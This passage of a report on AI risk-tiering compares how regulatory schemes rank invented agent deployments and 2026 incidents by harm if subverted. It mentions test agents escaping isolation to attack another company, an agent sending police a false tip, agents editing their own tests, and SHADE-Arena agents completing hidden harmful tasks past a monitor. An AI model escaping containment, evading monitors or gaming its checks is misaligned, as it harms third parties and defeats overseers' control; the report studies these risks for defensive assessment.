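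Their comparison between sectors is less useful for ranking because it sets a mild banking failure against a severe utility failure. They write that an AI failure at a bank might cause an unneeded fraud alert, while one at a utility might cut off power or water. But a hijacked payments agent could empty a bank's accounts, and a hijacked chatbot at a utility might only give customers the wrong opening hours. Sector is a reasonable first guess about severity, but an assessor still has to examine each deployment.

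### Failure effects and decisions

| Sector | What determines the tier or level of scrutiny | What a higher tier brings | Error or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: conventional models | Exposure and purpose | More rigorous testing, validation and monitoring | Error and misapplication |
| Banking: generative and agentic AI | Consequences, transferred agency and human oversight | Possibly tighter limits on autonomy, stronger controls and more independent validation | Both |
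| Medicine | Patient's situation and the role of the output | More evidence and outside review | Mainly error; separate rules cover attacks |
| Aviation | Effect of failure; a separate scale for shared authority | Stricter development; more evidence on how people and AI work together | Mainly error; a separate process covers attacks |
| Infrastructure | No common tiers; advice depends on function, consequence and response time | People keep safety decisions, with limits and fallbacks | Both |

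Ranking by the effect of failure is natural for machines that can injure people directly. An aircraft that descends too steeply hits the ground whether a sensor fault, a software bug or a hijacker caused the descent. Engineers can list most of a flight control's possible actions, because its function is fixed and physical laws limit what it can do. Crashes are hard to miss, and investigators study them in detail, so engineers can correct earlier judgements about severity. The EU's product safety rules, which are concerned with what happens if a component fails, draw on the same tradition.

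A credit model causes harm only through what the bank does with the number it produces. The same estimate might matter little in a research report and a great deal in setting the terms of every mortgage, so supervisors reasonably rank the model by the decisions it informs. Those decisions also have legal consequences, such as whether a bank holds enough capital. Medicine considers both direct harm and harm through decisions. The FDA can judge a pacemaker by what happens when it stops, but diagnostic software affects patients mostly through what clinicians decide.

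The approach based on decisions suits AI agents less well, because they can act without anyone deciding first. A payments agent that transfers $5,000 acts directly, as a valve does, while a credit score informs a decision. A bank could start as aviation does, by asking what would happen if the agent sent every payment it could to the wrong account. The bank should record the agent's autonomy on a separate scale, so that an approval step doesn't hide the size of the payments.

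Aviation could borrow the OCC's attention to permissions. An airline might judge a maintenance-scheduling agent by the effect of a wrong schedule, even though the agent's account can also mark inspections as complete. That access could do more harm than a wrong schedule. The FDA's question about harm to many patients would be useful in every sector, because a grid operator or a bank can overlook a shared supplier as easily as a hospital can.

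Aviation's full assurance process would be much harder to transfer. It is meant for stable designs that engineers certify and then change only under tight control, whereas a company may connect a new tool to an agent in an afternoon. A bank with 300 agents couldn't meet dozens of objectives for each one every time its permissions changed. But the bank could still classify the effect of failure whenever someone requests a new permission, and require a full review only if that permission would move the agent into a higher tier.

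## Testing the rankings on the same deployments and on real incidents

Scoring the same deployments under several schemes shows disagreements that are hard to spot from the rules alone. The six invented deployments below are specific enough to score under the EU AI Act, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, FIPS 199, the Agent Risk Classification framework (ARC) and a ranking by harm if subverted.

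| Deployment | What it does and can reach | What limits it | Organisations using the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note summariser | Summarises records for hospital doctors, 500 patients a day, and flags dangerous drug interactions; a class IIa medical device | Cannot change records or send data out; a separate pharmacy check catches four in five missed interactions | 20 |
| CV screener | Ranks 30,000 job applications a year; recruiters read only the top tenth | Cannot contact anyone; an auditor checks its rankings every three months | 200 |
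| Payments agent | Pays invoices of up to $5,000 to any account, up to 40 an hour, without approval | The bank's cap of $50,000 a day; accountants check the payments after each weekend | 10,000 |
| Coding agent | Writes a software supplier's code and releases it to a product that updates itself at 3,000 customers | Automated tests, which the agent can edit | 1 |
| Grid adviser | Tells an electricity company's control room which lines to switch; the company has 2 million customers | Cannot operate equipment; operators have a few minutes to act and usually follow its advice | 3 |
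| Security agent | Disconnects or wipes any infected computer among the same company's 9,000, including those in the control room | Nothing that it cannot switch off | 10 |

To put such different harms in one order, suppose that a serious injury counts as $1 million, an unfairly rejected application as $500 and an hour without power as $10 per customer. If someone subverted each deployment, the harm before anyone stopped it might be:

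- **Note summariser:** $14 million. Each day, five patients have a dangerous interaction that the summary hides. The pharmacy catches four, and the hospital takes two weeks to notice the pattern.
- **CV screener:** $1.5 million. In the three months between audits, a hijacker pushes 3,000 of 7,500 applications to the bottom.
- **Payments agent:** $150,000, which is the daily cap over a three-day weekend.
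- **Coding agent:** $600 million. A malicious update costs each of the 3,000 customers $200,000.
- **Grid adviser:** $120 million. Operators follow one piece of false advice, and all the customers lose power for six hours.
- **Security agent:** $507 million. The hijacker wipes every computer, which cuts power for 24 hours ($480 million) and leaves the company to rebuild the machines at $3,000 each ($27 million).

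Each of these figures covers one deployment. If the product itself were corrupt, every organisation using it could suffer the same harm, so the last column of the next table multiplies each figure by the number of organisations.

The classifications in the table are illustrations based on each scheme's published rules, and no authority has issued them. They assume a Canadian federal department or US agency runs the deployment where a scheme requires it. They also treat the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties as already in force.

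| Deployment | EU AI Act | Canada | FIPS 199 | ARC | Subversion rank, one deployment | Subversion rank, whole product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Not high-risk | Outside | High | High | 1 ($600 million) | 3 ($600 million) |
| Security agent | Not high-risk | Outside | Moderate | High | 2 ($507 million) | 1 ($5.1 billion) |
| Grid adviser | Probably high-risk | Outside | High | High | 3 ($120 million) | 4 ($360 million) |
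| Note summariser | High-risk | Probably outside | High | High | 4 ($14 million) | 6 ($280 million) |
| CV screener | High-risk | Level II | Moderate | High | 5 ($1.5 million) | 5 ($300 million) |
| Payments agent | Not high-risk | Outside | Moderate | High | 6 ($150,000) | 2 ($1.5 billion) |

Six deployments make 15 pairs. FIPS 199 puts seven pairs in the same order as the subversion ranking of single deployments, reverses two and ties six. The AI Act puts three in the same order, reverses six and ties six. Canada's assessment puts one in the same order, reverses four and ties ten, and ARC ties all 15. These counts are weak evidence of how the schemes would do on an ordinary company's agents, because several of the six examples were chosen to expose disagreement.

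### Where the schemes disagree

FIPS 199 does fairly well here because, in three of the deployments, a hijacker would do harm by corrupting the information that the agency rates. Tampering with code, grid data or clinical notes could have severe effects. The scheme underrates the security agent, which holds mostly logs and alerts but has authority over every computer. But a careful assessor could count the administrator passwords as information and raise the rating to high.

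ARC puts all six in its top tier because each scores a 3 on at least one dimension. The summariser and the CV screener handle regulated personal data, and the payments agent can execute transactions. ARC's extension for coding agents covers four deployment models, from autocomplete to agents connected to live systems, and the last kind is expected to be high-risk. The top tier is sensible for the coding agent, but the CV screener is in the same tier, so ARC doesn't help a security team choose between them.

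Canada's assessment covers only the CV screener. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists résumé screening among the activities in scope, and the screener could plausibly get a raw score of about 65 out of 169 (38%), which would put it at Level II. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to automate candidate evaluations* is a real assessment of a similar system, a pilot in which software called Knockri conducts and scores structured job interviews.

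The note summariser is probably out of scope because choosing a patient's treatment is not normally an administrative decision. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* covers a tool that does almost the same work on veterans' medical records. That tool is in scope because officials use its summaries to decide on disability benefits. A hijacker could hide a fact from the reader of either tool's summaries.

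Whether the AI Act treats the summariser as high-risk depends on its medical device class. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, which explains official guidance on how the Act fits with medical device law, devices in class IIa and above are high-risk, but an ordinary class I device is not, because no outside body assesses it.

The grid adviser is harder to classify. It resembles the anomaly detector that counts as high-risk in the European Commission's draft. But the Commission excludes a system that warns a control room of coming outages, partly because a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. A hijacker, however, could suppress a true warning or send false ones until the operators ignored them. The Commission also lets assessors consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. This is reasonable in a subversion ranking only if the system cannot disable the backup.

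The payments agent ranks last only because of the bank's cap. Without the cap, the loss over the weekend would be $14.4 million, about the same as the summariser's $14 million, but the agent's AI Act class and ARC tier would not change, and it would still fall outside Canada's assessment. As a product, the agent ranks second even with the cap, because 10,000 firms use it. FIPS 199 matches the product ranking much less well, with two pairs in the same order and seven reversed, because it rates each system separately.

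### Why the AI Act puts CV screening above the coding and security agents

The European Commission says recruitment belongs on the high-risk list because hiring is the main way into the labour market, so one decision can shape a person's career and livelihood. It also says employers know much more than applicants and have more power. In one of its examples, a ranking tool could put candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities at the bottom.

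The CV screener could do harm without being hijacked. Suppose it unfairly rejects 2% of applicants because it learned from biased hiring decisions. If each rejection costs the applicant $500, the 600 rejections would cost applicants $300,000 a year at this employer and $60 million a year across all 200. The applicants would probably never find out why they were rejected. By contrast, the security agent might work as intended for years and prevent several attacks. If the aim is to protect people from systems in normal use, it makes sense to put stricter duties on the screener.

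This order is wrong for ranking systems by the harm they could do if subverted, because a hijacked screener can only reorder applications. The coding agent could do 400 times as much damage as the screener, and the security agent 338 times as much. These ratios depend on rough estimates, but even if the harm to each rejected applicant were 100 times greater, the screener's total would be $150 million, still far below the other two. Some of the screener's harm can also be reversed, unlike a death during a power cut, because the employer can reconsider rejected applicants, although some will have taken other jobs.

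The Act's list does not include software development, and its cybersecurity exclusion removes the security agent. The Commission also says that a component designed only to prevent damage caused by third parties is not a safety component in critical infrastructure, which would exclude an agent that only stops intruders. A company that used the Act's classes to set its security team's priorities would therefore start with the CV screener and might never review the two most dangerous agents.

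### What tiers the systems behind the 2026 incidents would have had

Four incidents described earlier offer a rough test of the rankings. The tiers below are estimates based on each system's purpose and access before the incident. They treat each scheme as if it could apply to the system's operator.

| System | EU AI Act | Canada | FIPS 199 | ARC | Subversion ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents, which broke into Hugging Face | Probably exempt | Outside | Low or moderate | High | Bottom if the assessor trusts their isolation, otherwise top |
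| AISI's test agents, which targeted real people and projects | Not high-risk | Outside | Low or moderate | High | Upper |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent police a false tip | Not high-risk | Outside | Low | High | Middle |
| Meta's agent, whose wrong answer led to a data exposure | Not high-risk | Outside | Moderate | Probably high | Upper, through the employees who act on its answers |

The first three systems were running in tests, which Canada's assessment and the AI Act largely leave out. To avoid burdening researchers, the Secretariat excludes systems in a sandbox or test environment if their results don't affect decisions about real clients. A pilot that affects some real clients is in scope. The exemption works for a model that only calculates a benefit score, since the score harms nobody if officials ignore it, but it works badly for an agent, which can hurt people even if nobody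 uses its results. Even without an exemption for tests, the Act's list of high-risk uses would not cover cybersecurity tests or browsing tasks.

FIPS 199 would probably have rated the first three systems low or moderate because they held mainly test material. The rating would have risen if they had also stored something valuable, such as an unreleased model, but the increase would have reflected the danger of theft and not what the agents could do to others.

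ARC would have put all four systems in or near its top tier, mainly because they acted with little or no supervision. This is weak evidence that ARC ranks systems well, because it also puts all six invented deployments there, and a scheme that places nearly every agent in the top tier will seldom miss one that later causes an incident. A fair test would also count the agents that ARC placed there but that never caused an incident.

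A subversion ranking could have failed badly on the Hugging Face case. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated, so a reach map based on the design would have shown almost nothing beyond the test environment, and the agents would have ranked near the bottom. But they got out and attacked another company. An assessor should calculate the harm with and without the isolation, and use the larger figure until someone has tested the isolation against models at least as capable as the ones inside.

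The ranking would have done better with Claude Haiku 4.5, because access to web forms was part of its task. One false tip did little harm, but an agent that could send thousands of forms, with a two-month delay before anyone noticed, should rank above one that can only draft text. The ranking of Meta's agent depends largely on whether the assessor knew that employees with access to sensitive systems would act on its answers, which is much easier to see after the incident.

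Regulators can investigate without relying on a tier. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But questions asked after an incident can't help regulators decide beforehand which systems to scrutinize.

### How complete inventories are

A system that is missing from an organisation's inventory has no rank. Governments publish more about their inventories than companies do. GAO, which audits US federal agencies, found that the tax authority's AI inventory left out several tools that officials said a contractor was providing to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the system would benefit the agency. In an earlier review, published in December 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported AI uses.

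Some agencies had no public inventory to check. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration published none from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one every year. It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development. FedScoop found that most of the roughly 40 agencies in the latest government-wide release reported more uses than the year before, but the number disclosed as high-impact varied widely between agencies. Some of this variation must reflect real differences in the agencies' work, so it does not prove that any one agency is underreporting.

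Most of the listed uses were in pilots or not yet deployed. Including them is good practice because three of the four incidents above happened in tests.

Companies also have to find AI that employees use without permission. In a survey of 31,000 people that Microsoft and LinkedIn published in 2024, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI products, and because the survey mostly concerned chatbots, it does not show how many unapproved agents hold company credentials. But if an employee connects a personal AI assistant to a work mailbox, no owner will declare that deployment.

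A company can reduce the gap by not relying on owners alone. It can search its login service for every program that holds a credential, then check payment records for AI subscriptions. Comparing two lists also gives an estimate of what both have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of agents on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose owners declare 240 agents, a search of credentials finds 200, and 160 are on both lists. The estimate is 240 × 200 ÷ 160 = 300. Together the lists contain 280 different agents, so about 20 are missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other. Employees who hide an agent from their manager may also run it through a personal account, which the search could miss, so the true number is probably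 higher.

### When to reassess a system

A rank can become wrong as soon as someone gives an agent a new tool. Canada requires departments to update a system's assessment when its functions or scope change. The Secretariat lists significant changes such as better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients and use for another service. It also lists changes that do not bring an older system under the rules, such as security patches, a move to cloud hosting and retraining that does not significantly affect how the system works.

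Those exceptions make sense if the concern is how the system decides, but less sense if the concern is subversion. Moving the CV screener to a cloud service could let that service's administrators read or change it. Retraining could install a backdoor without changing the system's ordinary results. A security patch usually reduces risk, but it also gives the supplier a way to change the system, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed.

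ARC's triggers are closer to what a subversion ranking needs. It calls for reassessment after new integrations, wider data access or a move to a more autonomous kind of deployment, and acknowledges that each assessment is only a snapshot. A company should add three triggers:

- a new model version, because the new model might escape limits that held the old one
- the loss of a limit outside the agent, such as a payment cap or an approval step
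- a large increase in the number of organisations or agents that depend on the same product.

Software can redraw the reach map after each change, so that only a change of tier prompts a full review. It should compare the new blast radius with the one from the last full review, because a series of small changes can add up. If the bank raised the payments agent's daily cap by 10% every month, no single increase would look important, but after a year the cap would be about $157,000, more than three times the original.

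The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests reviewing a system more often if it is at Level III or IV, serves many clients or works in a changing environment. This is a reasonable use of reviewers' time, but if a system is wrongly placed at Level I, they may take longest to correct the mistake. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of low-ranked systems.

### Exercises that assume the system is already compromised

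An exercise can test the predictions in a reach map. Testers take over an agent's account, or replace its model with one that follows their instructions, then see how far they can get and how long it takes anyone to stop them. They don't first have to find a working prompt injection, because the exercise measures the consequences of subversion, not its likelihood.

For the coding agent, the testers might try to put a harmless marker file into the next release. They would record which controls the agent could change, whether the file reached the final build, and when someone noticed it. They would stop before the release reached customers. If the agent edited the automated tests and nobody found the file for three weeks, the supplier would have evidence about both the agent's reach and its time to interruption. If a separate build system rejected the file, the $600 million estimate might be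 far too high.

In 2022, a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attacked the conventional network of a large critical infrastructure organisation at its request. CISA reported in February 2023 that the team got in by phishing, moved between sites and reached systems next to some of the most sensitive ones. Extra login checks kept it out of one of those sensitive systems. The organisation's defenders did not detect the team, even when it took 13 actions designed to provoke a response. CISA considered the organisation's security mature, so a company that has never run such an exercise should be cautious about assuming its staff would stop a hijacked agent within hours.

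The Zenity Labs demonstration described at the start came closer to this kind of exercise on AI agents, because its researchers traced how far one hijacked agent's access led, which a review of the agent's task would not have revealed.

*SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a monitor would notice an AI agent doing something harmful. The researchers gave agents an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, and counted a success only if the agent completed both without a second AI model flagging it as suspicious. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 27% of the time. The tasks took place in simulated environments and the models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to today's agents. The method is still useful because a company can run it with its own agent, permissions and monitor.

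Testers who fail to reach a system may have lacked time or skill, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. Testers also can't safely switch off a real control room, so for the grid adviser, the company could give operators false advice in a training simulator and count how often they follow it. If the operators rejected the advice 19 times out of 20, the company could give some weight to their judgement, provided that the false advice was as convincing as a hijacker's would be.

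### How owners could get a system into a lower tier

A lower tier usually means less work, so owners have a reason to describe their systems favourably, but there is little evidence that they do this deliberately. Canada's claims model stayed at Level I because of an answer about clients' vulnerability. That answer could have reflected strategy, haste or an honest judgement, and the published form cannot show which.

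Opportunities to get a lower classification are easier to identify. The summariser's maker could remove the drug warnings and argue that the system now only organises notes, which might take it out of the AI Act's high-risk class. The change would be real only if doctors then read the full record instead of relying on the summary. The grid adviser's provider could describe its output as extra information for operators instead of support for decisions on grid stability. In ARC, the payments agent's owner could score its authority as creating content instead of executing transactions. If authority had been its only score of 3, the agent would fall to the medium tier.

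The AI Act has some protection against this. Authorities can examine a provider's classification, order it to comply and fine it if it misclassified a system to avoid the duties. The European Commission also encourages buyers to check the EU database for systems that use the Act's exception. Of the two tests for a safety component in a product, the Commission describes the provider's control as high under the one based on the system's intended purpose and lower under the one based on what happens if the system fails. A ranking by harm if subverted is closer to the failure test, so rewording a sales brochure would not change a system's rank.

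Owners could still manipulate such a ranking by underestimating losses or claiming that someone would notice an attack immediately. They could also split one payments agent into ten, each with its own $50,000 daily cap. None would look important, but someone who hijacked their shared model could steal $500,000 a day. The company can prevent this by adding up the blast radii of agents that share a model, an account or an owner. It should also have someone other than the owner estimate the loss, using exported permissions and the results of exercises.

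Audits help only if owners expect them. Suppose a full review would cost a team $40,000 in delays. If the company audits 5% of low-tier systems, the penalty for a false answer would have to exceed $800,000 (40,000 ÷ 0.05) to remove the financial incentive to lie, which is unrealistic inside a company. If it audits half of the systems just below the threshold, the penalty for those systems only has to exceed $80,000. Systems just below the threshold are also the most worth checking. If 60 agents have estimated losses slightly below a $1 million threshold and only eight are slightly above, some owners have probably chosen their estimates to stay under it.
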